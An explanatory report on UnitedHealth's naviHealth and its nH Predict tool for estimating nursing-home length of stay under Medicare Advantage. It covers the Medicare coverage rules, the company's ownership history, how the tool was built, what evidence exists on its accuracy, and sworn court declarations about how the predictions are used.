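# nH Predict: how UnitedHealth's naviHealth used length-of-stay predictions in Medicare Advantage nursing-home care

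## Nursing-home rehabilitation under Medicare Advantage, and naviHealth's place in it

nH Predict is a software tool that estimates, among other things, how many days a patient will spend in a skilled nursing facility (SNF), a facility for people who need nursing or rehabilitation every day, usually after a hospital stay. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that reviews this kind of care for private Medicare insurers and that a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group bought in May 2020. In a proposed class action in federal court in Minnesota, patients and the estates of patients who have died allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of physicians when it stopped paying for their stays. UnitedHealth Group denies this in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a brief that it filed together with sworn declarations from naviHealth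 managers.

Medicare is the federal health insurance program for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays for care directly. A Medicare Advantage plan is a private insurance plan that provides Medicare benefits under contract with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. CMS pays the plan a fixed monthly amount per member, with more for members in poorer health, and the plan uses that money to pay for the covered care its members need. A shorter nursing-home stay therefore leaves the plan with more money, at least where it pays the facility by the day. At a hypothetical $500 a day, ending a stay after 18 days instead of 25 saves $3,500. But a patient who goes home too early may return to the hospital, and the plan pays for that too. If the patient instead needs long-term help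 with washing, dressing and eating, Medicare does not cover it, and the family or Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes, usually pays.

Medicare Advantage was designed partly to control costs. UnitedHealth Group cites a 1997 House report, according to which private plans would let Medicare use "innovations that have helped the private market contain costs". The main method is utilization management, in which the plan, or a company it hires, checks whether a member needs a service before or while the member receives it. CMS wrote in April 2023 that such checks help reduce inappropriate use of care. Plans therefore have a lawful incentive to shorten stays, but that doesn't establish whether a particular stay was ended too soon, which depends on what Medicare promises to cover.

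### The coverage test

The Social Security Administration's *Covered Level of Care* (2022) divides the test into three parts, all of which a patient must meet. The patient must need skilled nursing or skilled rehabilitation for a condition that the hospital treated, or for one that arose while the SNF was treating that condition. The patient must also need these services daily and, as a practical matter, be able to get them only as an inpatient in a SNF.

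Several of these terms have narrower meanings than in ordinary speech. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Level of care requirement* (2017), a service counts as skilled if a physician orders it, it requires the skills of someone like a registered nurse or a physical therapist, and such a person provides or supervises it. "Daily" means nursing seven days a week or therapy at least five, according to Provider's *PDPM Update SNF Level of Care Under PDPM Back to the Future*. The "practical matter" condition depends on whether other facilities or services are available, whether they would cost less in the individual case, and whether the patient's physical condition allows for them. UnitedHealth Group gives the example of a person who needs skilled rehabilitation but could effectively receive it at home, and who therefore does not qualify for a SNF.

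Coverage depends on the level of care a patient needs, not on whether the patient is expected to improve. A patient who needs daily skilled care to stay stable or slow a decline can qualify even with little or no prospect of recovery. The example in the Social Security Administration (2022) manual is a patient with terminal cancer who may have only months to live and who needs palliative treatment, periodic draining of fluid and careful skin care.

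Medicare covers up to 100 days of SNF care per spell of illness, and Revenue Cycle Advisor, a trade site for hospital billing staff, adds that coverage may stop earlier if the need for skilled services stops. Within that limit, the test sets no expected number of days for a broken hip, a stroke or any other condition. It does require, as Provider also lists, that the duration and intensity of services be reasonable and necessary for the patient's condition. A reviewer may therefore fairly ask whether a stay has gone on too long, but the answer depends on the individual patient's condition. How long similar patients stayed is relevant background, but it cannot settle whether this patient still needs a nurse or a therapist every day, because some patients in any group will need longer than the average.

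### One stay, from hospital to appeal

Suppose an 82-year-old woman has surgery for a broken hip. After a few days she no longer needs to be in the hospital, but she cannot yet walk safely, and her doctors recommend a SNF. In traditional Medicare she would first need an inpatient hospital stay of at least three days. For members of private plans, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Level of care requirement* lets a physician decide that direct admission to a SNF, without that stay, is medically appropriate.

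Her plan must agree to pay before she moves, a step called prior authorization. If the plan uses naviHealth, the request goes to a naviHealth nurse or therapist, who may approve it but may not deny it. If that reviewer cannot establish that she meets the Medicare test, a naviHealth medical director, who is a physician, decides. Federal rules give the plan up to 72 hours to decide an urgent request. If the request is denied, she can ask the plan to reconsider, and it again has up to 72 hours if the matter is urgent. If the plan upholds its denial, it must forward the case to an outside reviewer. Meanwhile, she waits in the hospital, goes home, or pays for the SNF herself.

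If the plan approves, she moves to the facility and a naviHealth care coordinator takes up her case. The approval is for a limited time, so the coordinator periodically collects records from the facility and carries out a continued-stay review, checking again whether she needs daily skilled care that only a SNF can practically provide. The coordinator can then authorize more days or refer the case to a medical director. The coordinator also talks to her family and helps plan her discharge, for instance by arranging home care or safety equipment. The same person therefore plans for when a patient will probably leave and reviews whether the plan should still pay, which is a large part of why it is hard to tell from outside what a prediction is for.

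According to the declarations of February 2026, naviHealth has about 1,500 care coordinators on continued stays, about 460 clinicians on prior authorization, and the equivalent of about 122 full-time medical directors. That is roughly sixteen nurses and therapists for each physician. The nurses and therapists cannot deny anything themselves, but they choose which cases to refer to the physicians, and when. The physicians see only those cases, and the staffing figures don't show how many there are, so the ratio doesn't prove that decisions are hurried.

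If the medical director decides that the patient no longer qualifies for coverage, the facility gives her a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, which includes the date payment will end and instructions for appealing. The plan, not the facility, makes the coverage decision, and UnitedHealth Group says that only medical directors make it at naviHealth.

Federal regulations require the facility to deliver the notice at least two days before coverage ends. Suppose it arrives on a Monday and names Wednesday as the last covered day. The patient, or a relative acting for her, then has until noon on Tuesday to request a fast appeal. The appeal goes to a Quality Improvement Organization, an outside body under contract with CMS, rather than to the plan. The plan must then send her a fuller document, the Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage, by the end of that day. The plan sends this document only if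 she appeals, so she may have to decide whether to appeal before she has seen the detailed reasons for the decision. The reviewers read the medical records and must give her an answer by the close of business on the day after they have the information they need, which in this example is Wednesday.

The plan pays through Wednesday in any case. If she wins, it keeps paying until it issues another notice, which it may do if it again concludes that she no longer qualifies. If she loses and is still in the facility on Thursday, she owes the cost from Thursday on. If the plan delays the decision by sending its records late, it pays for the additional days.

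A patient who loses can appeal further, but the later stages are slower. She has 60 days to ask the same organization to reconsider, and it has up to 14 days to reply. She can then appeal to an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and a federal court, in that order. The judge and the court each require a minimum amount in dispute. The plan does not have to pay for continued care while these appeals are pending. A family with savings can keep the patient in the facility and hope for a refund, but one without savings will probably take her home. In that case, by the time a judge rules, there may be no bill to refund and no way to make up the weeks of therapy she missed.

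### naviHealth's owners and clients

Plans can carry out these reviews themselves or hire a contractor, and naviHealth built its business as one of those contractors. The company was founded in 2012, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Optum scoops up post-acute care company NaviHealth*. Its early backer was the private equity firm Welsh, Carson, Anderson & Stowe. In August 2015 that firm sold a majority stake to Cardinal Health, a distributor of drugs and medical supplies, according to Ropes & Gray's *Welsh Carson and naviHealth Sell Majority Stake in naviHealth to Cardinal Health* (2015). Cardinal paid $290 million, according to *Cardinal Health acquires controlling interest in naviHealth for $290 million* (2015), published by its law firm, Jones Day.

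In June 2018, another private equity firm, Clayton, Dubilier & Rice (2018), announced that its funds would take about 55% of naviHealth and that Cardinal would keep about 45%. It described naviHealth as the largest manager of post-acute benefits for health plans, covering care after a hospital stay in a facility or at home, with more than two million insured members. Ron Williams, a former chief executive of the insurer Aetna who became naviHealth's chairman, attributed the sector's appeal to its "high levels of waste" and widely varying spending. The final terms differed slightly from those announced. Cardinal Health (2020) reported that in August 2018 it exchanged its 98% holding for $737 million in cash and a 40% share of the partnership that now owned naviHealth.

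Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, swore in a declaration for UnitedHealth Group that naviHealth started reviewing post-acute care for UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans on or around July 1, 2019. UnitedHealth did not own naviHealth until May 2020, when it bought the company through OptumHealth, the part of its Optum business that delivers care. Jones Day's *Cardinal Health sold minority ownership in NaviHealth, Inc. to OptumHealth* (2020) confirms the purchase from the seller's side. By then naviHealth managed post-acute services for about 4.5 million Medicare Advantage members, more than twice the 2018 figure. Gaining UnitedHealthcare as a client probably explains a good part of that growth, though no source breaks the number down.

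Optum never published what it paid for naviHealth, and reports based on unnamed sources give two different figures. Becker's Hospital Review's *Optum buys naviHealth* cites the Nashville Business Journal's figure of more than $1 billion. PE Hub's *CD&R makes 2.5x its money on naviHealth, exiting in under two years* puts the price at about $2.5 billion, including debt. Fierce Healthcare, citing PE Hub, reports that Clayton, Dubilier & Rice alone received $1.1 billion in cash, which may explain the gap.

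Cardinal Health's accounts allow a rough estimate of the sale price. Cardinal booked a pre-tax gain of $579 million when it sold its 40% share in May 2020, and it had valued that share at $334 million in its books eleven months earlier, which suggests that it received around $900 million. If the partners divided the price in proportion to their holdings, the whole company was worth close to $2.3 billion before debt. This estimate fits the $2.5 billion figure well, while "more than $1 billion" is true only as a lower bound.

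Optum said at the time that naviHealth would remain a standalone entity under its existing chief executive, Clay Richards. But UnitedHealth moved naviHealth's personnel records into its own organization in March 2022. The legal entity is still naviHealth, Inc., but it now does business as Home & Community, within a unit called Optum Home & Community Care Delivery. Court papers and most press reports still use the old name.

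naviHealth has always had clients besides UnitedHealthcare. Druga swore that it provides the same reviews to other insurers' Medicare Advantage plans. She did not name the insurers, but they have included Humana, one of UnitedHealthcare's largest competitors in this market. In 2020 naviHealth also served more than 140 hospitals in a Medicare bundled-payment program. The program holds a hospital responsible for the cost of a whole episode of care, including the weeks after discharge. An internal document or a former employee's recollection may therefore concern a Humana member, or a period before July 2019, when UnitedHealthcare had not yet hired naviHealth. To justify withholding naviHealth documents from before that date, UnitedHealth told the court that producing them would expose information about naviHealth's other customers.

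## What nH Predict calculates and what it learned from

The method behind nH Predict is older than naviHealth. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, trace it to SeniorMetrix, a small analytics firm that Tom Scully bought for $6 million and renamed naviHealth. Scully had run Medicare under President George W. Bush and was by then a partner at Welsh, Carson, Anderson & Stowe, naviHealth's early backer. He said on a podcast in 2020 that SeniorMetrix "had an algorithm."

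SeniorMetrix sold its software under the name LiveSafe. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2009) summarized an outside organization's request to compare "predictive modeling" with traditional ways of managing post-acute care, and listed three LiveSafe products as examples. *Private-Sector Hospital Discharge Tools* (Dobson, Davanzo and El-Gamil, 2015) lists Carle Hospital as a user of "LiveSafe by naviHealth", which measured mobility, daily activities and applied cognition (memory and communication, for example), the same three abilities that nH Predict scores. LiveSafe is therefore probably an earlier name for nH Predict, or at least for its direct predecessor, though it's unclear how much of the calculation changed.

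### The patient's details

Ross and Herman describe a care coordinator running the tool for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, who also had heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing. The coordinator typed in the diagnoses and used drop-down menus to record, among other things, how well the man could handle a spoon, follow a newspaper article and use the toilet without help. A few minutes later, the software estimated a stay of 17 days.

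naviHealth published the fullest account of the method in a white paper about a new Medicare payment formula, *Can Value-Based Rehabilitation in Skilled Nursing be Achieved with PDPM?* (Leibensberger, Terrell and Gaetano, 2019). The paper describes the questionnaire as a component called nH Predict | Function. It has a bank of 269 questions, with items from an existing instrument, the Activity Measure for Post-Acute Care, but the user needs to answer only 20 to 25 of them. The software places the questions on a common scale of difficulty (item response theory) and chooses each new question based on the answers so far (computer-adaptive testing). For instance, if a patient can climb a flight of stairs, asking whether he can sit up in bed adds little information.

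The answers produce a score for each of the three abilities. According to naviHealth's *Partnering for Success in the Patient Driven Payment Model (PDPM)* (2020), a slide deck for nursing homes, naviHealth takes the patient's function at admission from the evaluations of physical, occupational and speech therapists. The slides also call for repeat assessments during the stay and at discharge. The scores therefore depend on what the therapists wrote and how carefully the coordinator read it. The coordinator in STAT's account had 27 patients, and up to 40 in one recent week, and said nobody could capture all the necessary information at that pace.

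The next step is to find similar patients from the past. Leibensberger and colleagues name three characteristics that naviHealth used for matching:

- the function score at admission
- medical complexity, which ranks the patient's other illnesses by severity
- the impairment group, one of 17 categories for the main diagnosis

Ross and Herman also list age and living situation. The tool's report includes the patient's date of birth and usual living setting, according to MedCity News' *How naviHealth is harnessing data to improve patient outcomes* (2018), but the calculation may not use them. naviHealth has the information, since it asks facilities for each patient's living setting and available caregiver support, according to its *Clinical Documentation Submission Requirements* (2020). It is unclear whether a woman who lives alone gets a longer estimate than an otherwise similar woman who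 lives with her daughter.

### The six estimates

Allysia Druga, the naviHealth vice president, listed six outputs in her declaration for UnitedHealth Group. The tool estimates how much function the patient may gain in the facility, how much help the patient will need from caregivers afterwards, the potential for returning to the hospital from the facility, the length of stay, and the intensity of therapy. The sixth output is more a description of past cases than a prediction, since it shows where similar patients went after discharge.

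The white paper expresses caregiver need as hours of unskilled help, and therapy as hours per day and total days of treatment. It does not list readmission risk, which naviHealth may have added later. Ross and Herman describe a six-page report with a target discharge date and a predicted length of stay, sometimes given to a tenth of a day. MedCity News mentions a simpler version for patients, with plain language and graphics.

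None of these estimates establishes whether a patient meets Medicare's coverage test. Expected functional gain is the most relevant, but coverage doesn't depend on improvement. The published lists of inputs also leave out treatment orders. Medicare counts intravenous antibiotics as a skilled service, for example, but no public information shows that the software considers whether a doctor has prescribed three more weeks of them.

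### What is secret, and whether "AI" is a fair name

naviHealth has described the central step only in outline. The software finds earlier patients who resemble the new one and derives its estimates from what happened to them. The public accounts don't explain how many earlier patients go into each estimate or how close the match must be. Nor do they explain whether the predicted stay is a mean, a median or the result of a more elaborate formula, or whether the tool calculates a margin of error. UnitedHealth Group objected to handing over the data, rules and source code on the ground that they have no bearing on a contract dispute.

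The patients' lawyers call the tool an "AI Model", while the company calls it a "data-driven care support tool". "Predictive algorithm" is a safer description than "AI", because from what is known, the tool is AI only in the broad sense that includes any software that makes predictions from data. Comparing a patient with similar earlier patients is ordinary statistics, and item response theory is decades old. naviHealth may use machine learning to choose or weight the matches, which would make "AI" more fitting, but no public document shows this. According to STAT, a coordinator types in the answers, and the software doesn't read the medical record itself.

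### What a predicted stay means

Suppose five earlier patients closely resemble a new one and stayed 9, 12, 14, 18 and 30 days. This example is invented and does not show naviHealth's method. The mean stay is 16.6 days, and the median, or middle value, is 14 days. The mean is higher because of the 30-day stay. Two of the five patients stayed longer than the mean.

If the software had predicted 16.6 days for each of these five patients, it would have been exactly right on average because the errors cancel out. But it would have been wrong for each patient by between 1.4 and 13.4 days, or about six days on average. That may be good enough for planning, since installing a shower rail at home a week early does little harm. But if the plan stopped paying for everyone at 16.6 days, one patient would lose 1.4 days of covered care, another would lose 13.4, and the three who left earlier would gain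 nothing.

Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in Seattle, argued to Ross and Herman that the neediest patients suffer if payment follows an average, and that nobody can know at admission what will happen later. Matching on severity partly addresses this objection, because it compares a patient with a severe stroke to others who were about as badly off, but it can't predict a fall or an infection in the second week. Leibensberger and colleagues write that care teams adjust the expected stay as obstacles to discharge come up, which would address much of the remaining objection if teams did so reliably.

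The prediction may be based on patients at top-performing nursing facilities, rather than on a plain average of similar patients. In the white paper, naviHealth compared each patient with a "Best Practice" set of records, which came only from facilities it chose for their efficiency and their patients' functional results. (naviHealth also offers a tool for comparing facilities, nH Perform, according to its *Post-Acute Care Management*.) The white paper calls the resulting number of days a target. It doesn't state outright that the live tool uses the same records, but the tool probably uses them or something similar. The white paper describes the technology as giving nursing homes "utilization targets", and a naviHealth vice president told MedCity News that the tool helped set "best practice expectations".

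If only the patients in the invented example who stayed 9, 12 and 14 days were in top-performing facilities, a prediction based only on them would drop to 11.7 days, and four of the five patients would have stayed longer than that. That might be a sensible goal for a nursing home that wants to improve, but it would be a poor forecast of when a patient in an ordinary nursing home will be ready to leave.

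According to the white paper, stays at one large health plan in the Northeast went from 29% above the target to 3% below it between 2014 and 2019, and the average stay fell from a high of 18.7 days to a low of 14.1. Both pairs of figures imply a target of about 14.5 days, so at the high point patients stayed about four days longer than the target on average, even after naviHealth had adjusted for how ill they were.

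Those patients do not seem to have fared worse as their stays got shorter. naviHealth reports 3% fewer readmissions, about 4–6% more discharges to the community and similar function at discharge, while therapy rose from 546 to 630 minutes a week. It reports similar trends in the Midwest and Southeast. But the company produced these figures itself and included no comparison group, so we can't tell whether its program caused the changes. A minority of patients could also have left too soon without it being visible in the averages.

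### What past stays record

A database of past stays records when patients left, which is not always when they had recovered. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that length of stay is "not some biological variable". It also depends on whether a patient has family to help, can get around her home, and can pay for more care herself. If one woman leaves on day 12 because she has run out of money and another because she can walk again, the database records a 12-day stay for both. Software that learns from both stays will predict short stays for patients who resemble either woman.

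An insurer's decision to stop paying can have the same effect. Suppose the patient in the invented example who stayed 30 days had instead lost coverage and gone home on day 20. The mean would fall from 16.6 days to 14.6, so the next similar patient would get a prediction two days shorter, although nobody had recovered faster. If the plan then ended every such stay at 14.6 days, the next mean would be 12.8, and the one after that would be lower still.

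That spiral is an extreme case, because some patients stay longer by winning appeals, getting extensions or paying for their own care. It also assumes that the tool uses a mean. The median in the example is 14 days whether the longest stay lasted 30 days or 20. How much past cutoffs affect the predictions therefore depends partly on a formula that isn't public.

It also depends on whose stays are in the database. MedCity News reported in 2018 that the tool drew on 4 million patient records, which naviHealth had been collecting since the mid-1990s (presumably through predecessors, since the company itself dates from 2012). By 2023 Ross and Herman reported 6 million. A spokesperson told them the database covers other Medicare Advantage members and includes their location and level of "social vulnerability". A senior clinical manager said it was built from providers' reports on the type, length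 and outcomes of care. Druga swore that the model uses data only from SNF stays. But naviHealth did not disclose exactly where the records came from, or how they break down by age, race, gender and income.

The oldest records predate Medicare Advantage in its present form, which took shape under President Bush, so they must come from earlier private plans or other payers. naviHealth's own payment cutoffs cannot have shortened those stays. Some of the records may even make the predictions too long. Ross and Herman note that nursing homes for decades kept patients as long as possible to raise their profits.

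Leibensberger and colleagues make much the same argument as Obermeyer when they discuss therapy. Until October 2019, Medicare's formula paid nursing homes more for providing more therapy. The combined share of the two highest therapy categories rose from 24% in 2002 to 76% in 2012. The white paper concludes that patients may have received the care that paid best rather than the care they needed. If that is true of the therapy in older records, there is little reason to treat the lengths of stay as a pure measure of need.

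Past cutoffs could matter more in the newer records. If the 2018 and 2023 figures describe the same database, it grew by about two million patients between those years. naviHealth was reviewing stays for millions of plan members during that time, so it probably managed many of the stays in the new records. Before July 2019, these could not have included stays by UnitedHealthcare's members, but they could have included stays by members of naviHealth's other client plans. If the tool learns from these stays, its earlier predictions can influence its later ones. The public accounts don't show whether it does, or whether naviHealth chose a fixed comparison set years ago, which would rule out that influence.

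Choosing records from top-performing facilities would address part of Obermeyer's objection. A nursing home that routinely sent patients home before they had recovered should score badly on function and be excluded. But a facility may also look efficient because its patients have money, accessible homes and relatives who can take time off work. Their short stays would become the target for patients who have none of these, unless the matching accounts for these differences.

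### Evidence on accuracy

Neither naviHealth nor independent researchers appear to have published a test of how accurately nH Predict estimates a patient's length of stay. Ross and Herman found in 2023 that naviHealth had published no study of the tool's real-world performance, did not share the results of any internal testing, and could not point them to a peer-reviewed study that compared predicted discharge dates with patients' outcomes. The "90% error rate" in the patients' complaint does not measure prediction error.

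Several former employees told Ross and Herman that nH Predict helped them understand a patient's condition and likely needs, and objected only to how the company used it. But the coordinator who got the 17-day estimate had seen such predictions for several years and doubted this one immediately. These accounts don't establish the typical error in days.

Comparing predictions with actual stays at the plans naviHealth manages would not be enough either. If a company tries to get patients out by the predicted date, many will leave around then, whether or not the prediction was any good. The white paper's figures have this problem, because stays could fall from 29% above target to 3% below whether the target was accurate or arbitrary.

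A better test would use patients whose coordinators and medical directors never saw the prediction. It would measure the typical error in days and the share of patients who stayed longer than predicted, with separate results by diagnosis, income and living situation. To be relevant to coverage, it would also have to count how many patients still needed daily skilled care on the predicted date. naviHealth could probably do some of this with its existing records, since the white paper's data include function scores at admission and discharge.

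## How UnitedHealth says the prediction is used

UnitedHealth gave its most detailed account of nH Predict on February 4, 2026, in a brief opposing the patients' demand for more documents. It supported the brief with declarations from two naviHealth managers, signed under penalty of perjury. Allysia Druga has worked at naviHealth since 2016 and has been vice president of clinical operations since 2021. Dr. Andrea Vogler joined in 2020 and has overseen the training of naviHealth's medical directors since 2024. According to the company, nurses and therapists use the tool to plan a patient's care and discharge, and physicians decide on coverage by applying Medicare's rules.

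UnitedHealthcare's Evidence of Coverage, the document that sets out the terms of a member's plan, states that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about care. If naviHealth works as the company describes, a clinician makes every decision, as the document promises, and the patients' main allegation, that software took the physicians' place, is wrong.

### Who can approve and who can deny

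Druga says naviHealth has about 2,300 clinical staff. About 2,000 are nurses and therapists who review requests and stays, and the lawyers call all of them care coordinators in the brief. The rest are medical directors and, presumably, staff who handle appeals and letters, since Druga lists no other work.

The nurses and therapists can approve care but not deny it. They send doubtful cases to a physician, so refusing or ending a stay takes two clinicians. At least on paper, this is a real safeguard against automatic denials.

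According to Vogler, the medical director then reviews the patient's own clinical information against the Medicare criteria. New medical directors train for eight to twelve weeks. Specialists in each type of facility teach them the federal rules and supervise them as they practice applying the criteria. UnitedHealth Group also agreed to produce documents showing that medical directors' pay does not depend on the number or percentage of requests they approve or deny. If the documents do show this, they rule out the most obvious financial motive for a medical director to end a stay too soon.

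The company cited the same division of roles when it resisted handing over the coordinators' performance measures. It argued that coordinators cannot deny coverage, so how naviHealth evaluates them can't show that physicians relied on nH Predict. By that argument, even the 1% target that STAT reported would be irrelevant.

The argument is strong if physicians review each case independently, but much weaker if they usually accept the coordinator's view. Ars Technica's *UnitedHealth uses AI model with 90% error rate to deny care* (2023) accepts that physicians make the decisions but points out that case managers advise them. Coordinators also choose which cases to refer, so pressure on them could increase denials even if no coordinator issues one.

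Druga swore that naviHealth uses the tool only for SNF care, not for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals. Vogler added that naviHealth does not manage the length of stay in those two settings for UnitedHealthcare's members. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota accepted Druga's statement because the patients had offered no evidence against it. This limit on the tool's use is the best-supported part of the company's account, and it means that a refusal to pay for a stay in a rehabilitation hospital is not, by itself, evidence about nH Predict.

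### Prior authorization before and after May 2023

UnitedHealth Group asserted in the brief that naviHealth's physicians "have never relied on nH Predict" when denying requests for prior authorization, and that coordinators have not used the tool for any part of those reviews since May 2023. The brief cites Druga's declaration for both claims, but she did not swear to the first.

She swore that naviHealth does not currently use nH Predict in prior authorization. She also swore that from 2019, when a reviewer referred a request for SNF care to a medical director, the workflow called for the reviewer to run an nH Predict report. Only a medical director could deny a request. naviHealth removed the report from this workflow in May 2023.

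There may be an innocent reason for this. If the medical director approved the stay, the coordinator planning it would already have the report. That explanation would be more convincing if reviewers also ran reports for requests they approved themselves, but Druga doesn't say whether they did. Or naviHealth may have wanted the medical director to read the report as background, though Druga doesn't say whether medical directors received it. Druga also doesn't explain why the practice ended. In April 2023, a month before it ended, federal regulators finalized a rule requiring Medicare Advantage plans to follow traditional Medicare's coverage rules, according to Healthcare Dive. The two events may be connected, but the timing is the only evidence for that.

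The brief and the declaration differ in a similar way on continued stays. The lawyers wrote that medical directors apply the Medicare criteria "without relying on nH Predict". Druga swore that naviHealth does not use the tool or its reports to deny care, and that only medical directors make those decisions, by applying the Medicare criteria. The difference may just be loose drafting, since a physician who considers only the Medicare criteria is not relying on a prediction. But the lawyers' assertion is not evidence, and Druga's statement does not rule out a physician being swayed by the predicted discharge date in a close case.

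### How a prediction can change when coverage ends

The most important use the company admits is scheduling. Druga swore that nH Predict helps set the dates for continued-stay reviews, at which the coordinator either authorizes more days or refers the case.

It makes sense to time reviews by predicted length of stay, because a fixed interval would suit some patients badly. Someone recovering from a severe stroke who will probably need a month of care gains nothing from a review on day 5. For someone who will probably go home on day 9, a review on day 7 or 8 is well timed, because the family needs to arrange equipment and help by then. UnitedHealth Group also notes that Medicare requires periodic assessments in nursing homes, the first by the eighth day. That rule covers the facility's own assessments for payment purposes, so it shows that regular checks are normal but doesn't support using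 a predicted length of stay to time an insurer's reviews.

A review date can affect coverage even if the physician never sees the prediction. Consider again the 82-year-old woman with the broken hip, and suppose that the software predicts a stay of 16 days:

1. The coordinator sees the prediction and schedules a review for day 14, to leave time for the required two days' notice.
2. On day 14, the therapy notes show that the woman can walk across a room with a walker but cannot yet climb the steps to her front door. The coordinator is unsure whether she still needs daily therapy in a facility, and refers the case.
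3. A medical director reads the records up to day 14, applies the Medicare criteria, and concludes that she could now manage with therapy at home.
4. The facility gives her the notice that day, and coverage ends on day 16, exactly as predicted.

If the coordinator had scheduled the review for day 21 instead, nobody would have questioned her coverage on day 14. If she had then become dizzy and fallen on day 18, the same physician, applying the same criteria to the records on day 21, might well have approved more time. Even without a fall, coverage would have lasted until at least day 23. In both versions a physician made the decision without relying on nH Predict, but the prediction changed the day payment stopped.

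This result would not necessarily be wrong. If every review were correct, an earlier review would never take away care that Medicare covers, because the plan would approve a patient again if she still qualified. It would only stop the plan from paying for days after she no longer qualified, which is a legitimate purpose of review. The risk from mistakes and close calls grows with the number of reviews.

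Suppose, as an invented example, that each review has a 5% chance of wrongly ending coverage for a patient who still qualifies. A patient who needs 28 days and has reviews on days 7, 14 and 21 has a 14% chance of losing coverage too soon (1 − 0.95³). If her predicted date is day 16, and the coordinator instead reviews her on days 7 and 14 and then every second day from day 16 through day 26, she has eight reviews and the chance rises to 34% (1 − 0.95⁸). This calculation treats the mistakes as independent. In practice the difference would probably be smaller, because a coordinator who judged a patient correctly on day 14 is likely to do so again on day 16. Druga does not describe how often reviews take place or whether they become more frequent around the predicted date.

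The company says the coordinator is "ultimately responsible" for the schedule and sets it by clinical judgment. A coordinator who reads that the woman has developed an infection can move the review from day 14 to day 21, whatever the software predicted. If coordinators do this readily, the prediction is only a starting point and should do little harm to patients whose recovery is visibly slow. It could still affect a patient who looks well on day 14 and gets worse on day 18, because the coordinator can't adjust the schedule for a setback that hasn't happened yet.

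The strength of this answer depends on how often coordinators depart from the dates the prediction suggests, and on whether they can do so without trouble from their managers. Druga addresses neither point. Someone could test the first with naviHealth's records by comparing the predicted discharge date, the review dates and the date of any referral for many patients. The claim about clinical judgment would look doubtful if referrals bunched just before the predicted date even among patients with very different progress notes, and much more plausible if they followed changes in the patients' condition.

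### The company's public wording, 2023 to 2026

UnitedHealth has consistently denied that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, but its description of what the tool does has varied. In November 2023, when the lawsuit began, its subsidiary Optum told Ars Technica that the company used the tool "as a guide" to inform providers, families and other caregivers about the help a patient might need in the facility and at home. Optum added that coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. A spokesperson gave Healthcare Dive the same explanation of coverage decisions.

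UnitedHealthcare described the tool differently in February 2025, after a judge let two of the patients' claims go forward. It said its clinical care support team used the tool "to suggest the care and services they should be receiving", according to a Minnesota Star Tribune article republished by InsuranceNewsNet as *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. The company again said that only medical directors make coverage decisions.

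Suggesting what care patients "should be receiving" goes further than informing families about what they "may need". It is also closer to the coverage question, since Medicare pays for skilled care only if the patient needs it. One press statement doesn't support a strong conclusion, though, and the company may only have wanted the tool to sound helpful. Becker's also repeated the older "guide" statement in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, about a September 2025 ruling, and said Optum had provided it earlier.

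None of these press statements mentions using the prediction to help schedule reviews. That use appears in the brief and in Druga's February 2026 declaration, but Druga does not say when coordinators began doing this. They may already have been doing it in 2023, in which case the "guide" statement left out the use closest to a coverage decision.

The next public reply came in June 2026, after a federal inspector general reported on denials by plans that used naviHealth. The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth's $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors* (2026) reports the company's reply that the algorithm doesn't dictate how long patients can stay, and that its use is appropriate and in line with regulators' guidance. Taken literally, this claim is weaker than the one from 2023, because a prediction can influence a decision without dictating it. The difference isn't good evidence of a retreat,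 though, because the article paraphrases the reply and also reports the company's usual denial that the algorithm made coverage decisions.

In the same article, Sandeep Dadlani, who runs UnitedHealth's data and technology division, Optum Insight, told reporters, "We only approve using AI. We never deny using AI." He was talking about the company's AI in general. His statement fits nH Predict poorly because, according to Druga, the tool helps time reviews that can end in approval or referral to a physician with the authority to deny coverage.

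UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on September 4, still denies that the company wrongfully delegated the evaluation of claims to nH Predict. It admits that coverage decisions for care after a hospital stay can come before or during the stay, which was never really in dispute. An answer lists which allegations the defendant contests. It isn't evidence, and this one adds no detail about how coordinators or physicians use the tool.

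### What a sworn account of policy can establish

It is reasonable to accept Druga's sworn statement that naviHealth's policy reserves denials for physicians, because sworn statements are most credible on facts that the company's own records could easily disprove. By February 2026, UnitedHealth Group had given the patients' lawyers 18,690 pages of administrative records on the named patients. Its exhibits also include a "Medical Director Review Form" for one of them, so naviHealth documents at least some of its physicians' reviews. If coordinators or software were issuing denials with no physician involved, these records should show it, and Druga would be reckless to lie about it under oath.

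Her declaration is weaker evidence of what happens in practice. Druga describes the workflow as naviHealth designed it, and Vogler describes the physicians' role and training. Neither reports checking a sample of cases or gives figures for how many cases coordinators refer, how many of those the physicians deny, or how long a physician spends on each file.

Those figures would help show whether physicians or coordinators effectively make the decision. If coordinators recommended denial in 100 cases and physicians denied only 40, the physicians would clearly be disagreeing with them. If physicians denied 98, the referral might be the real decision, with the physician only confirming it, or coordinators might be referring only the clearest cases. The denial rate alone wouldn't show which. Druga's description would be accurate at either rate.

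Vogler does not mention nH Predict. As the manager who oversees physician training, she could probably have stated whether a medical director reviewing a continued stay can open the patient's nH Predict report, or sees the predicted discharge date in the coordinator's notes. The company's lawyers refer in the brief to documents on what medical directors learn about the tool, so the physicians apparently know about it, though they may well learn not to use it for coverage decisions. Without a statement from Vogler on this, the company has offered no sworn account from a physician of what part, if any, the prediction plays in the physicians' reviews. Her silence is not an admission, since the company filed these declarations to resist a request for documents and not to present its whole defense.

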